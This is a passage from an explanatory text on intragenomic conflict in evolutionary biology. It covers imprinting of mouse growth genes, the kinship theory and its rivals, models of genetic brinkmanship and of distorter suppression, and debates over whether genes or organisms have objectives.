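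In the same model, unequal relatedness causes no conflict over a female's resistance to harm. She has more offspring if resisting reduces her reproduction less than the injury would, and her male relatives benefit from those extra offspring too. Selection on all her genes therefore favours resistance under the same conditions. The genes' relatedness to her neighbours affects the strength of selection but not its direction. Conflict requires a trade-off in which an individual gains at the expense of relatives who are more likely to carry some of its genes than others.

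### Why one copy falls silent

Such a conflict ends with one copy completely off, rather than both copies at an intermediate level. Suppose a fetus demands more as the total output of one locus rises. The patrigene would leave the most copies of itself if the total were 10 units, and the matrigene would if it were 6. Each starts at 4 units, for a total of 8.

A mutation that raises the patrigene's output to 5 spreads, because it brings the total closer to 10. Selection on the matrigene then favours lowering its output to 3, which brings the total back to 8. After three more rounds the patrigene makes 8 units and the matrigene none. The matrigene's output cannot fall below zero, so it can no longer offset increases in the patrigene's output, which rises to 10 and stays there.

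Biologists call this result "the loudest voice prevails", since the copy with the higher optimum for total output sets it. That copy is the patrigene at loci whose products promote demand and the matrigene at loci whose products inhibit it, and the other copy is silenced. The kinship theory therefore predicts that genes that increase what a fetus takes from its mother will be active when inherited from the father, and genes that limit it will be active when inherited from the mother. Faria and colleagues obtained this kind of silencing in simulations of their own model, which involved harm to females instead of demands on a mother.

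### *Igf2* and *Igf2r* in mice

Two mouse genes provide the classic evidence. *Igf2* makes a protein, IGF2, that stimulates the growth of the fetus and placenta. *Igf2r* makes a receptor that removes IGF2 from the fluid around cells and so limits growth.

*Parental imprinting of the mouse insulin-like growth factor II gene* (1991) describes mice in which geneticists had disrupted *Igf2*. Pups that inherited the broken copy from their father grew poorly, but pups that inherited it from their mother were normal. Pups with two broken copies looked like those with only a broken paternal copy, as expected if the maternal copy contributes nothing. Direct measurements confirmed that embryos used only the paternal copy, except in two tissues in and around the brain, where both copies were active. Hughes and colleagues report that mice without working *Igf2* are about 60% of normal size.

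Breaking the maternal copy of *Igf2r* has the opposite effect from breaking the paternal copy of *Igf2*. In *Loss of the imprinted IGF2/cation-independent mannose 6-phosphate receptor*, Lau, Stewart and colleagues found that pups developed normally when they inherited the broken *Igf2r* from their father. When they inherited it from their mother, they were 25 to 30% larger than their siblings and had more IGF2 in their blood, and most died around birth with heart defects.

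Earlier experiments showed that disrupting *Igf2* as well saves these pups from death and makes them dwarfs, so the excess growth depends on IGF2. But the receptor also binds other molecules. Hughes and colleagues changed a single amino acid in the receptor, which weakened its binding to IGF2 about a hundredfold and barely affected its binding to two other molecules. Embryos that inherited this version from their mother weighed 14 to 22% more than normal, and about 40% of the pups survived to adulthood. Failure to remove IGF2 is therefore enough to cause the overgrowth and many of the deaths.

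An animal without a growth factor is expected to stay small, so the support for the kinship theory comes from the match between what each gene does and which parent's copy is active. Another pair of mouse genes shows the same match. *Antagonistic roles in fetal development and adult physiology* reports that newborns without a working paternal *Dlk1* were small, and newborns without a working maternal *Grb10* were overgrown.

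The theory also predicts that the effects of imprinting depend on the mating system. Ashbrook and Hager describe crosses between a largely monogamous species of North American deer mouse and a promiscuous relative. The hybrids' growth depended on which species was the mother and which the father, as the theory predicts if selection for drawing more resources from the mother has been stronger on the promiscuous species' paternally inherited genes. But some genes were still imprinted in the monogamous species, where imprinting should have no advantage under the theory. Selection may have been too weak to remove an ancestral pattern, or the species may be less monogamous than it appears. Humans are another partial exception, since according to Hughes and colleagues both copies of *IGF2R* are often active in human tissues.

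### Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes

Two rare human disorders arise from the loss of the same cluster of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. Children missing the paternal copies have Prader-Willi syndrome, while those missing the maternal copies have Angelman syndrome. Both disorders involve intellectual disability and problems with feeding and growth.

Úbeda (2008), in *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, reviews how well the symptoms of Prader-Willi and Angelman syndromes fit the kinship theory. Before weaning, infants with Prader-Willi syndrome suck poorly and are underweight, as the theory predicts if they have lost genes that raise demands on the mother. Infants with Angelman syndrome suck for unusually long periods, though with poor coordination, which also fits. After weaning, however, children with Prader-Willi syndrome develop an insatiable appetite and often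 become obese, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that losing paternally inherited genes would make them eat less.

Haig and Robert Wharton proposed that solid food takes less of a mother's resources to provide than milk. A child who eats more solids drinks less milk, which benefits the mother's later children. Patrigenes that reduced a child's appetite for solids would then prolong its demand for milk, and a child without them would overeat. Úbeda objects that it is unclear why a child would eat solids instead of milk, rather than in addition to it.

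Úbeda's explanation is that fathers provide more food after weaning. Food that a child takes from its father leaves less for his other children. Those with a different mother may share the child's patrigenes but not its matrigenes. In Úbeda's model, a large enough contribution from the father reverses the expected pattern of imprinting, even if he still gives less than the mother. Patrigenes would then restrain appetite after weaning. Úbeda cites arctic wolf fathers, which feed their pups four times as often in the second half of the summer, after weaning, and owl monkey fathers, which transfer about three-quarters of the food their weaned young receive. But he knew of no study that had measured whether fathers in hunter-gatherer societies provide more after weaning.

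Both proposals came after doctors had described the symptoms, and they make different assumptions about who bears the burden of feeding a child. The overeating is therefore weak evidence for the theory. The infant symptoms are better evidence, although losing several genes at once could make a baby suck poorly just by weakening it.

Mokkonen and Crespi (2015), in *Genomic conflicts and sexual antagonism in human health*, list several genes, active only when inherited from the father, whose loss makes mouse pups suck less. One of them, *Magel2*, belongs to the Prader-Willi cluster. Pups without it have fewer of the brain cells that make oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and feeding, and a single injection of oxytocin after birth rescued them. General weakness is therefore a less likely explanation for the reduced sucking, at least for that gene. But loss of function damages many things,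 so stronger evidence would come from genes, active only when inherited from the mother, whose loss makes otherwise healthy pups suck more.

### Rival explanations

Patten, Ross and colleagues (2014) judged in *The evolution of genomic imprinting* that two other theories had stood up to scrutiny about as well as the kinship theory. Neither requires maternally and paternally inherited genes to conflict over how much a fetus should take from its mother.

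Wolf and Hager (2006), in *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*, argue that imprinting helps offspring match their mothers. Suppose mothers vary in how much milk they produce, pups vary in how hard they demand it, and pups do best when their demand matches their mother's supply. If the same gene affects both traits, a pup that uses only the copy from its mother will match her more often than a pup that also uses its father's, so selection favours silencing the paternal copy.

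Ashbrook and Hager report that mouse pups fare better with foster mothers of their own mother's strain, which gives the premise some support. The theory also predicts that more imprinted genes will be active from the mother's copy than from the father's. The 2013 catalogue showed this pattern in mice, but in humans most were active from the father's copy. The human result is weak evidence against the theory, which concerns only genes involved in interactions between mother and young.

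The other theory, proposed by Troy Day and Russell Bonduriansky, starts from genes that benefit one sex and harm the other. Every father has successfully reproduced as a male, so the copies he passes on tend to suit sons, and a mother's copies tend to suit daughters. Imprinting could let each sex use the copy that suits it better. Geneticists have found imprinting that differs between the sexes, but Ashbrook and Hager say it does not follow the predicted patterns.

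Haig's main objection to explanations based on matching applies to both. These explanations usually require more than one allele to persist at the locus, because choosing between two identical copies makes no difference. Selection tends to remove such variation over time, yet some genes have stayed imprinted for long periods of mammalian evolution. The kinship theory does not require this variation, because it depends on the total output of the two copies rather than the difference between them.

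A dispute over *Grb10* shows how hard it can be to tell whether conflict explains a particular case of imprinting. The gene is imprinted in mouse pups and also affects the mother's milk supply. *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* (Wilkins 2014) discusses an experiment in which disrupting the gene in a mother compensated for its loss in her pups. The experimenters saw this as coadaptation. *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* replied that coadaptation could explain imprinting in the pups but not in the mother's mammary tissue, and that the kinship theory correctly predicted the pups' weights. The prediction about weight holds only if mice in the ancestral population were more closely related through their fathers than through their mothers, the reverse of the usual assumption. *Coadaptation between Mother and Offspring* (Wolf, Cowley and Ward 2015) answered that the kinship theory explains many loci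 but should not be the default explanation wherever someone can construct a scenario compatible with it.

Ashbrook and Hager note that a significant number of imprinted loci do not fit the kinship theory's predictions, and that the rival theories make such different assumptions that one experiment can rarely decide between them. For genes that control fetal growth, though, the kinship theory is much stronger than its rivals. It explains why *Igf2* and *Igf2r* have opposite effects and are expressed from copies inherited from opposite parents, which neither rival predicts as directly. Imprinting need not have the same origin at every locus to count against organisms having a single objective. It is enough that matrigenes and patrigenes have different optima for the same trait at some loci.

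### Brinkmanship between many loci

The loudest-voice result predicts the output of one locus but not the size of the fetus. *Igf2* is expressed from the paternal copy and *Igf2r* from the maternal copy, and no single fetal size suits both paternal and maternal genes. Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, propose that the outcome depends on how much danger to the shared body each side can tolerate.

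Escalation could endanger the body in several ways. Raising the output of a growth gene may disturb other traits it affects, and high output may also be more erratic. Two strong opposing forces also leave the body vulnerable if one fails, as in the mice without maternal *Igf2r*. Most of those pups die, which benefits neither their patrigenes nor their matrigenes.

In the model, two offspring born in succession to one mother divide a fixed resource. The current one gets a share *y* and the next gets 1 − *y*. A share *y* adds 1 − (1 − *y*)² to an offspring's fitness, so the first half of the resource adds 0.75 and the second half only 0.25. If nothing were at risk, a gene in the current offspring would leave the most copies at *y* = 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is its relatedness to the next. For matrigenes, *r* is one-half, so the best share is 2/3. For patrigenes in a fully promiscuous population,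 *r* is zero, so the best share is the whole resource. The mother is equally related to both offspring, so her genes would do best with an even split.

Each side then "pulls" by making products that move the share towards its optimum. If both pull equally, the share stays at the midpoint, about 0.83. If one pulls harder, the share moves its way. Pulling also reduces the current offspring's fitness by λ*k*², where *k* is the average of the two pulls and λ is how risky pulling is. The next offspring may recover a fraction *q* of this lost fitness, for example if an early miscarriage leaves the mother with more to give.

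Selection on each side favours pulling harder until the gain from moving the share a little further equals the loss from the added damage. Patrigenes gain only through the current offspring, at a rate of 2(1 − *y*) for each unit by which the share rises. Matrigenes gain when the share falls, because the next offspring receives more, at a rate of 2*y*. They count that gain at half value and subtract what the current offspring loses:

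½ × 2*y* − 2(1 − *y*) = 3*y* − 2.

Write *D* for the damage that comes with each unit of movement. Patrigenes bear all of it. Matrigenes bear *D*(1 − *q*/2), since the next offspring recovers a fraction *q* and they are related to it by one-half. At equilibrium, therefore,

2(1 − *y*) = *D* and 3*y* − 2 = *D*(1 − *q*/2).

If nothing is recovered, *q* is 0, the two left-hand sides are equal, and *y* is 0.80. If everything is recovered, *q* is 1, the matrigenes' left-hand side is half the patrigenes', and *y* is 0.75. Both values of *y* are closer to the matrigenes' optimum of 2/3 than to the patrigenes' optimum of 1.

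The matrigenes have two advantages here. First, at the midpoint the current offspring already has most of the resource, so a little more is worth a third of a unit to patrigenes, while a little less is worth half a unit to matrigenes. Selection on matrigenes therefore tolerates more danger for the same shift in allocation. The second advantage appears only when the next offspring can recover something. Damage to the body is then less harmful to matrigenes than to patrigenes, which gain nothing when that sibling benefits. Kennedy and Higginson compare this leverage to brinkmanship in the Cold War, when a state could gain by raising a shared danger to a level its rival could not accept. The genes need no foresight, because selection on patrigenes stops favouring escalation at a point where selection on matrigenes would still favour it.

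In this version of the model, the riskiness λ affects how hard each side pulls but not how the resource is divided. With *q* at 0, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the average pull from 0.67 to 0.22 and leaves the share at 0.80. The total damage falls from about 0.044 to 0.015 (on a scale where the whole resource is worth 1), because both sides pull much less when pulling is riskier. A gene with the average relatedness of one-quarter would also favour a share of 0.80, but here the struggle harms the fetus as well. At λ = 0.1, both patrigenes and matrigenes would leave more copies if neither pulled and the share stayed at the midpoint.

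Timing can reverse the result. Some genes may act earlier in development than others, and if the later ones respond to what has already happened in the same body, the side that acts first can use up most of the tolerable risk. With λ = 0.5 and nothing recovered, the current offspring gets about 0.89 if the patrigenes act first and 0.71 if the matrigenes do. When pulling is very safe, acting first is a disadvantage, because the other side responds to escalation by escalating further.

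Kennedy and Higginson acknowledge that nobody has tested whether genes respond to one another in this way. The version in which both sides act at once requires only that selection act on each side given the other's average behaviour. But its exact shares depend on the chosen formulas for damage and for the effect of pulling, and no one has measured either in a real intragenomic conflict. The figures of 0.80 and 0.75 illustrate how unequal stakes in a shared body could decide a conflict, and are not estimates for any mammal.

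## The view that each gene has its own objective

In Kennedy and Higginson's model of pregnancy, the fetus gets a share of its mother's resources that is optimal for neither the genes it inherited from her nor those it inherited from its father. It is easy to calculate which share would be best for each set of genes, but it is unclear what the fetus itself is maximising. Some biologists conclude from cases like this that objectives belong to genes, and that an organism has an objective only to the extent that its genes have the same optimum.

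### From selfish genes to coreplicons

The idea goes back to the biologist George Williams in 1966 and to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Its central argument, as Ågren and Patten explain, is that genes are the lasting beneficiaries of selection because they pass from parent to offspring, while bodies and their traits are destroyed every generation. Dawkins asked "what is a single selfish gene trying to do?" and answered, as a shorthand, that it is trying to become more numerous.

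On this view, the unity of an organism needs an explanation. Its genes cooperate in building an eye because, under fair inheritance, each leaves more copies when the body sees well. A meiotic driver leaves more copies by disabling sperm that don't carry it. Both cases are explained by selection for genes that leave more copies, whereas a theory in which organisms are the maximisers has to treat the driver as an exception.

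In *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, Cosmides and Tooby (1981) worked out which genes should have the same objective. They divided the genome into sets of genes whose fitness "is maximized in the same way" and called each set a coreplicon. The autosomes form one coreplicon. Genes outside the nucleus that pass only through mothers, such as most mitochondrial genes, form another, and any that pass only through fathers form a third. Chromosomal factors that determine sex form up to two more if they are inherited independently of the autosomes.

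Two coreplicons are in harmony over a trait to the extent that the same changes to it help both spread. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes both benefit from an efficient metabolism, so Cosmides and Tooby expected them to cooperate over metabolism, but to conflict over sex, reproduction and help for relatives. They also expected the mechanism that makes animals male or female to change often, because it determines which coreplicons reproduce together. The rodents in which an altered X offsets a driving Y fit this prediction.

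Other biologists had suggested that no small part of a genome could act much against the rest, because selection on the rest would neutralise it. Cosmides and Tooby replied that having more genes does not guarantee control of a trait. A virus with little DNA can redirect a cell with far more, and a single mutation called *transformer* turns female fruit flies into sterile males. They saw no reason to expect that every mutation that benefits one coreplicon will be matched by another that exactly cancels its effect. Their examples show that a few genes can have large effects on a body, but not that such effects last, since selection would tend to remove a mutation that sterilises its carriers.

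Their list treats the autosomes as a single set. Geneticists discovered imprinting in mammals in the 1980s and 1990s, and Haig's kinship theory then divided this set because it assigned separate inclusive fitnesses to the maternal and paternal copies at one locus. Two genes can therefore have different objectives even when each is passed to half of the carrier's offspring.

### What counts as a gene

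At his most explicit, Dawkins defined the gene as all copies of a particular allele, spread across many bodies. Gardner and Welch, in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, object that an allele comes with a particular effect, so it is more like a strategy than an agent that could choose between strategies. They assign the objective to a single physical stretch of DNA, which could have had a different sequence and a different effect. Gardner and Ubeda do the same, and add that only a physical copy has a parent of origin. The same allele may be a matrigene (inherited from the mother) in one mouse and a patrigene (inherited from the father) in another, so the allele as a whole cannot be on one side of a conflict between matrigenes and patrigenes.

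Haig's own definition is closer to Dawkins's. *The strategic gene* (Haig 2012) groups the physical copies responsible for an effect with the copies that receive it. It also describes imprinting as a conditional strategy, in which one allele plays a maternal role in some generations and a paternal role in others.

These definitions give the gene different objectives, though they don't change which alleles spread. For a single physical copy, the objective is inclusive fitness, because copies in relatives count too. Such a gene can be altruistic, reducing its own transmission to increase that of copies elsewhere. Gardner and Welch therefore consider the theory of the selfish gene misnamed.

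They also gave the theory a mathematical basis. Suppose a gene could produce any of several effects, and let *H* be the inclusive fitness that each effect would give it. Assign every allele an arbitrary number *g*, for instance 1 to one allele and 0 to all others, so that the average of *g* is that allele's frequency. Gardner and Welch prove that, in one generation, selection changes the average of *g* by

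cov(*H*, *g*),

the covariance between inclusive fitness and *g* across all the genes in the population. An allele whose carriers have above-average *H* becomes more common. If every gene already has the best available effect, selection changes nothing and no new allele can spread by selection. If all genes fall equally short of the best effect, selection still changes nothing until a better allele appears, which then spreads.

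This proof justifies treating genes as if they had objectives, but it does not imply that genes achieve those objectives. Mutation, chance and complicated interactions between genes can keep a population away from the optimum. The proof also assumes that every position in the genome is equivalent, so it does not directly cover an X chromosome and an autosome in the same body. Gardner and Ubeda's later version covers this case by adjusting relatedness for reproductive value, which is the contribution that a gene in a given kind of individual is expected to make to the distant future.

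### How Gardner and Ubeda define conflict

In symbols, the inclusive-fitness effect of a change in a trait, for one gene in the body that shows it, is

Δ*H* = *r*₁Δ*w*₁ + *r*₂Δ*w*₂ + …,

where each Δ*w* is the change in one affected individual's reproduction and each *r* is the gene's relatedness to that individual (one for its own carrier). The gene's optimum is the feasible value of the trait that gives it the highest *H*. Gardner and Ubeda define intragenomic conflict as a difference between the optima of two genes in the same genome.

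Two genes conflict over a change only if Δ*H* is positive for one and negative for the other, so that selection on them acts in opposite directions. If Δ*H* is 3 for one gene and 1 for the other, selection on both still favours the change.

This definition corrects several earlier ones. Under a widely used definition from 1996, genes are in conflict whenever the spread of one allows another with the opposite effect to spread in the same individuals. This is too broad because it includes ordinary fine-tuning. If the members of a population are smaller than the optimum size, a mutation that increases size may spread even if it slightly overshoots the optimum, and selection then favours mutations elsewhere in the genome that reduce size, although every gene has the same optimum throughout. Cosmides and Tooby's definition is too narrow because it excludes conflict between genes with the same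 pattern of inheritance, such as matrigenes and patrigenes. Definitions that require a gene to gain within the organism while reducing the organism's fitness are also too narrow.

### An autosome and an X chromosome in one male

Two genes can differ in their relatedness to the individuals a trait affects, or in the trait's average effect on those individuals' reproduction. Gardner and Ubeda divide the conflicts caused by differences in relatedness into two kinds. Origin conflict arises over relatives who are not the carrier's descendants, because the genes may have come from different parents. Destination conflict arises over descendants, because the genes have different chances of reaching them. Situation conflict arises because the genes tend to occur in different kinds of body or social setting, so the same trait has a different average effect for each.

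They illustrate all three with an autosomal gene and an X-linked gene in the same male. In each case, the act or trait leads to the loss of *C* offspring and the gain of *B* offspring.

| Act or trait | Kind of conflict | Selection on autosomal genes favours it if | Selection on X-linked genes favours it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping his mother's other offspring | Origin | *C*/*B* < 1/4 | *C*/*B* < 1/2 |
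| Caring for his daughters | Destination | *C*/*B* < 1/2 | *C*/*B* < 1 |
| Growing a costly ornament | Situation | *C*/*B* < 1/2 | *C*/*B* < 1/3 |

Conflict exists only when *C*/*B* lies between a row's two thresholds. Selection on each gene favours the act or trait when *C*/*B* is below both thresholds and opposes it when *C*/*B* is above both.

The top row is the case worked through earlier, in which the siblings have different fathers.

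An autosomal gene in a father reaches each daughter with probability 1/2, but every daughter inherits his X. Suppose that caring for his daughters reduces his number of offspring by one (*C* = 1) and increases theirs by a total of 1.5 (*B* = 1.5). *C*/*B* is 2/3, which is below 1 but above 1/2, so selection on X-linked genes favours the care and selection on autosomal genes opposes it. If he gave the same care to his sons, selection on his X-linked genes would oppose it however small *C* was, since no son inherits his X.

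The ornament attracts predators to any animal that grows it, but brings extra matings only to males. With equal numbers of the two sexes, half of all autosomal genes are in males. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so only a third of X-linked genes are in males. An autosomal gene therefore gains from the ornament if *B*/2 exceeds *C*, and an X-linked gene gains if *B*/3 exceeds *C*.

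This example assumes that the gene has the same effect in both sexes. A gene that responded to male hormones could produce the ornament only in males, and selection on both autosomal and X-linked genes would then favour the ornament whenever *B* exceeded *C*. This is why Gardner and Ubeda describe situation conflict as a difference in information. They put green-beard genes in the same class, because a green-beard gene and a gene elsewhere in the genome can differ in how likely their carrier's neighbours are to have the beard.

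Meiotic drivers and transposable elements are in destination conflict with the copies they displace, and matrigenes and patrigenes are in origin conflict. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes can be in both kinds of conflict at once. X-linked genes can be in all three kinds of conflict with the rest of the genome, so Gardner and Ubeda suggest that the X is a likely "hotspot" for traits that harm the organism.

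Each of these thresholds is calculated as if the gene in question had complete control of the trait. Gardner and Ubeda say that predicting the outcome requires a further model of how the genes share control. Ågren and Patten distinguish a gene's agenda from its power, and describe a case in which the agenda doesn't predict which alleles spread. Patten found in a genetic model that alleles benefiting males could spread more easily on the X chromosome than alleles benefiting females. This is contrary to the expectation that X chromosomes, which spend two-thirds of their time in females, would accumulate alleles that benefit females at males' expense.

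That result depended on assuming full dosage compensation, which gives a male's single copy of an X-linked gene the same effect as a female's two. Nearly every female carrier of a rare allele has only one copy. X-linked alleles are in females twice as often as in males, but if one copy has half the full effect, a rare allele has only half as much effect in females. In the ornament example, selection on a rare X-linked allele would then favour the ornament if *C*/*B* were below 1/2, the same threshold as for an autosomal allele. The optimum for X-linked genes would still differ from that for autosomal genes, but selection on new mutations would not favour changing the trait in different directions.

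### The organism as arbiter

Haig accepts that biologists can treat an organism as an optimiser when its genes have the same optimum. He argues that genes often have different optima in dealings among relatives, who share some of an individual's genes and not others. In these cases he regards the individual as an arbiter among competing interests. Organisms can still be well adapted on this view, but their traits need not be optimal by any one measure.

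The competing sets of genes may ally differently over different traits. *Intragenomic politics* (Haig 2006) proposes that genes affecting an offspring's demands on its mother fall into two "parties", one favouring greater demand and the other less. When there are equal numbers of sons and daughters, two-thirds of the offspring's X chromosomes come from mothers, compared with half of their autosomes. Haig therefore suggests that genes on the X may tend to restrain demand, while genes on the autosomes tend to increase it. This grouping would not carry over to the care of daughters, for example, where the X and the autosomes differ because of which offspring inherit them.

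The philosopher Samir Okasha writes that internal genetic conflict threatens the idea of the organism as an autonomous agent, and he compares this conflict to psychological conflict within a person. However, a person whose matrigenes and patrigenes have different optima need not feel torn, because genes can influence growth or appetite without producing competing desires.

Imprinting supports Haig's view better than meiotic drive does. A defender of the single objective could treat drive as an exception, saying that organisms maximise inclusive fitness except where genes compete within them. Gardner's *Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* discusses a related principle, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, that something can evolve adaptations only if selection within it is absent or negligible. Under the kinship theory, imprinting evolves through selection between individuals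 rather than within them, yet it is hard to interpret as an adaptation of the individual. A genome without drivers could therefore still lack a single objective.

Calling a compromise between matrigenes and patrigenes the organism's objective would only redescribe the trait, unless a biologist could work out in advance how much weight each set's inclusive fitness receives. If each set's inclusive fitness falls ever more steeply on both sides of its optimum, any outcome between the two optima maximises some weighted average of the two fitnesses. But the weights would depend on how the conflict turned out. In Kennedy and Higginson's model, the fetus's share depended on which set of genes acted first, even when its relatives and the value of the resource were the same, so the weights would have to change with the order in which the genes acted.

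### What averaging recovers

Gardner and Ubeda concede that conflict between matrigenes and patrigenes need not make an organism badly adapted. Averaging the interests of the two sets of genes gives exactly the individual's inclusive-fitness optimum.

The reason is that Δ*H* is a sum in which each effect is multiplied by relatedness. In the earlier example, a fetus's extra demand gives it one more offspring and a half-sibling three fewer, so Δ*H* is +1 for a patrigene and −½ for a matrigene, an average of +¼. Hamilton's relatedness of one-quarter between half-siblings gives the same total for the individual, 1 − (¼ × 3). The average and the individual's total are equal for every possible change, so the trait value that maximises the average of the two inclusive fitnesses also maximises the individual's.

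To find the individual's optimum, one has to average the inclusive fitnesses of its matrigenes and patrigenes rather than their optima. In the pregnancy model, the individual's optimum is 0.80, whereas the midpoint between the matrigenes' and patrigenes' optima is about 0.83.

Averaging therefore gives the individual a well-defined objective even when its matrigenes and patrigenes have different ones, but it does not ensure that selection produces the corresponding trait. When the "loudest voice prevails" at an imprinted locus, one copy sets the output and the trait moves away from the individual's optimum. Even when the conflict ends at that optimum, the opposing genes may damage the body, as they do in Kennedy and Higginson's model.

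The result also applies only to maternal and paternal copies of autosomal genes. In a male, an X-linked gene has a relatedness of one-half to his mother's other offspring, and an autosomal gene has a relatedness of one-quarter. Their equally weighted average is three-eighths, which is not the individual's relatedness by Hamilton's definition, and the argument gives no basis for deciding how much weight the X should have.

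At an autosomal locus without imprinting, selection already acts on a gene's average relatedness, so the gene's optimum is the same as the individual's and no averaging between conflicting optima is needed. Gardner and Ubeda say that such genes make up most of the genome and have relatively little scope for conflict with one another.

Gardner and Welch find that Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more entities than an explanation needs, can favor treating either genes or organisms as agents. Treating genes as agents explains both eyes and meiotic drive without also treating organisms as agents. But drive affects few traits, and it is simpler to explain an eye with one agent, the organism, than with a very large number of genes that share the same objective. Their theory also strictly requires an agent to have sole control of its strategy. A protein can meet this condition more easily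 than an eye, which depends on many genes and on the environment.

Genes can also have different objectives without any observable conflict. Like mitochondria, chloroplasts (the structures in which plants carry out photosynthesis) have their own genes, usually inherited from one parent, so the argument that predicts conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes should apply to them too. But Ågren and Patten report that conflicts involving chloroplasts seem to be extremely rare.

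## The view that the majority of genes gives the organism one objective

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity* that genes with different objectives may produce no visible conflict if selection on the rest of the genome cancels the effects of a selfish few. On his account, an organism can keep a single objective even though some of its genes would leave more copies if it had a different one.

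### Leigh's parliament

Leigh wanted to explain why meiosis is nearly always fair, given how much a gene can gain by biasing it. In a passage that Fromhage and Jennions quote, he compared the genome to a parliament in which each gene acts in its own interest, but "if its acts hurt others, they will combine together to suppress it".

The genes do not have to coordinate for this to happen. Suppose a fly has a selfish element on one chromosome that raises its own transmission but reduces the fly's number of offspring. A gene on another chromosome reaches half of those offspring whether or not the element is active, so the element reduces the number of copies of that gene that are passed on. A mutation in that gene that silences the element with little harm to the fly will therefore spread. The same holds for most of the fly's other genes. The exceptions include genes close to the element on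 the same chromosome, which offspring tend to inherit along with it.

In later work, Leigh called the genes that gain from a distortion the "cabal" and the rest of the genome the "commonwealth". He showed mathematically that selection could favour a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter, but Scott and West list four doubts that this one case did not resolve. Some kinds of distorter might escape suppression. Suppressors might spread too slowly to keep up with new distorters. Distorters might evolve in ways that make suppression less likely. Mating might separate distorters from their suppressors, so that the distortion returns.

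### When a suppressor spreads

In Scott and West's first model, a selfish genetic element called a trait distorter gains by shifting some trait of the organism an amount *k* away from the value that is best for the individual. A larger *k* increases both the distorter's transmission advantage, *t*, and the share of offspring that its carriers lose, *c*.

The suppressor is on a different chromosome. One copy silences the distorter completely and reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction *s*. In the main version of the model, the suppressor acts only in bodies that have the distorter. The fraction *s* does not depend on *k*, because this kind of silencing usually happens before the cell makes any of the distorter's protein.

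Suppose every individual has the distorter. Those without the suppressor have 1 − *c* offspring and those with it have 1 − *s*. A rare suppressor therefore multiplies each generation by

(1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*),

which is greater than one whenever *s* is less than *c*. If the distortion costs 30% of offspring and suppression costs 5%, the suppressor multiplies by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36.

Once the suppressor is common, most copies of the distorter are silent and have no transmission advantage. Individuals without the distorter also avoid the cost of suppressing it. Any remaining non-distorting copies of the gene therefore increase until the distorter disappears, and the trait returns to the individual's optimum. If the suppressor is always active, it spreads to every individual instead, and the distorter can survive as silent DNA.

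A weak distorter can therefore persist and shift the trait slightly, while a strong one creates selection for a suppressor that leads to its removal. Scott and West also found that strong distorters usually disappear sooner, because individuals with the suppressor have a larger advantage over unsuppressed individuals.

### Why weak distorters tend to become stronger

A distorter too weak to provoke suppression may still lose out to a stronger version of itself. The stronger version reaches more than half the offspring of individuals that have both, and it spreads if this gain exceeds the loss from having fewer offspring. By small steps, the distortion approaches a target at which the two balance:

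(d*t*/d*k*)(1 − *c*) = d*c*/d*k*.

The left side is the gain in transmission from a slightly larger distortion, counted over the offspring the carrier still has. The right side is the extra loss of offspring.

In one illustration, Scott and West use *t* = 0.87*k* and *c* = 0.9*k*^1.5. The target *k* is then about 0.30, where individuals lose just under 15% of their offspring. If suppression itself reduces offspring by 5%, a suppressor can spread once *k* passes about 0.15, so a distorter that starts out weaker than this will be suppressed about halfway to its target. But if suppression reduces offspring by 15%, the figure Scott and West use, the distorter reaches its target in small steps without suppression ever becoming worthwhile. Every individual would then have nearly 15% fewer offspring indefinitely.

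The result therefore depends on suppression reducing an organism's fitness only slightly. Scott and West argue that silencing a single gene is likely to have such a small effect. This seems plausible, but they infer it from how silencing works rather than from measurements of lost offspring.

Scott and West began by asking why theories of the sex ratio succeed despite so many known sex-ratio distorters, and only later built the general model. They also modelled three specific cases. The first two are an X chromosome that drives in males and an imprinted gene, active only when inherited from the mother, that increases help given to others. The third is a gene on a bacterial plasmid, a small piece of DNA that can pass between cells, whose product benefits neighbouring cells. Because the plasmid can spread to those neighbours, they are more likely to carry copies of its genes than copies of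 a gene on the main chromosome, so selection on the plasmid can favour making more of the shared product. In all three cases, the distorters either remained weak or provoked suppression.

### How much of the time a trait is distorted

The first model assumes that a suppressor soon arises by mutation. A second model allows for a delay. The genome has *γ* loci, and the cabal makes up a fraction *θ* of them. In each generation, each cabal locus has a chance ρD of producing a new distorter, and each commonwealth locus has a chance ρS of producing its suppressor.

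A new distorter therefore appears every 1/(*θ* × *γ* × ρD) generations, and its suppressor follows 1/((1 − *θ*) × *γ* × ρS) generations later. Suppose both spread quickly compared with these waiting times. The trait is then shifted by *k* until the suppressor arises, and returns to the individual's optimum until the next distorter appears. The average distortion is *k* times the fraction of the cycle spent waiting for the suppressor:

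*k* × (*θ* × ρD)/((1 − *θ*) × ρS).

With *k* = 0.6, *θ* = 0.04 and equal mutation rates, the average is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96, or 0.025. Genome size cancels out because doubling the number of loci makes both distorters and suppressors arise twice as often. If the cabal had half the loci, the average would be 0.6, the full strength of the distorter.

Scott and West estimated *θ* for three real cabals by dividing the number of genes in each by the number in the whole genome. The last column of the table gives the results of their formula with *k* = 0.6 and equal mutation rates.

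| Cabal | Distortion it favours | *θ* | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome in *Drosophila melanogaster* | More sons | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| X chromosomes and cytoplasmic genes in human females | More daughters | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Plasmids in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* | More production of shared goods | 0.036 | 0.022 |

The *E. coli* figure is an average across strains with different numbers of plasmid genes. The fly figure is for the Y, although most research on sex-ratio distorters in flies has focused on the X, which has far more genes. If a cabal had 15% of the genes, the same calculation would give an average of about 0.11.

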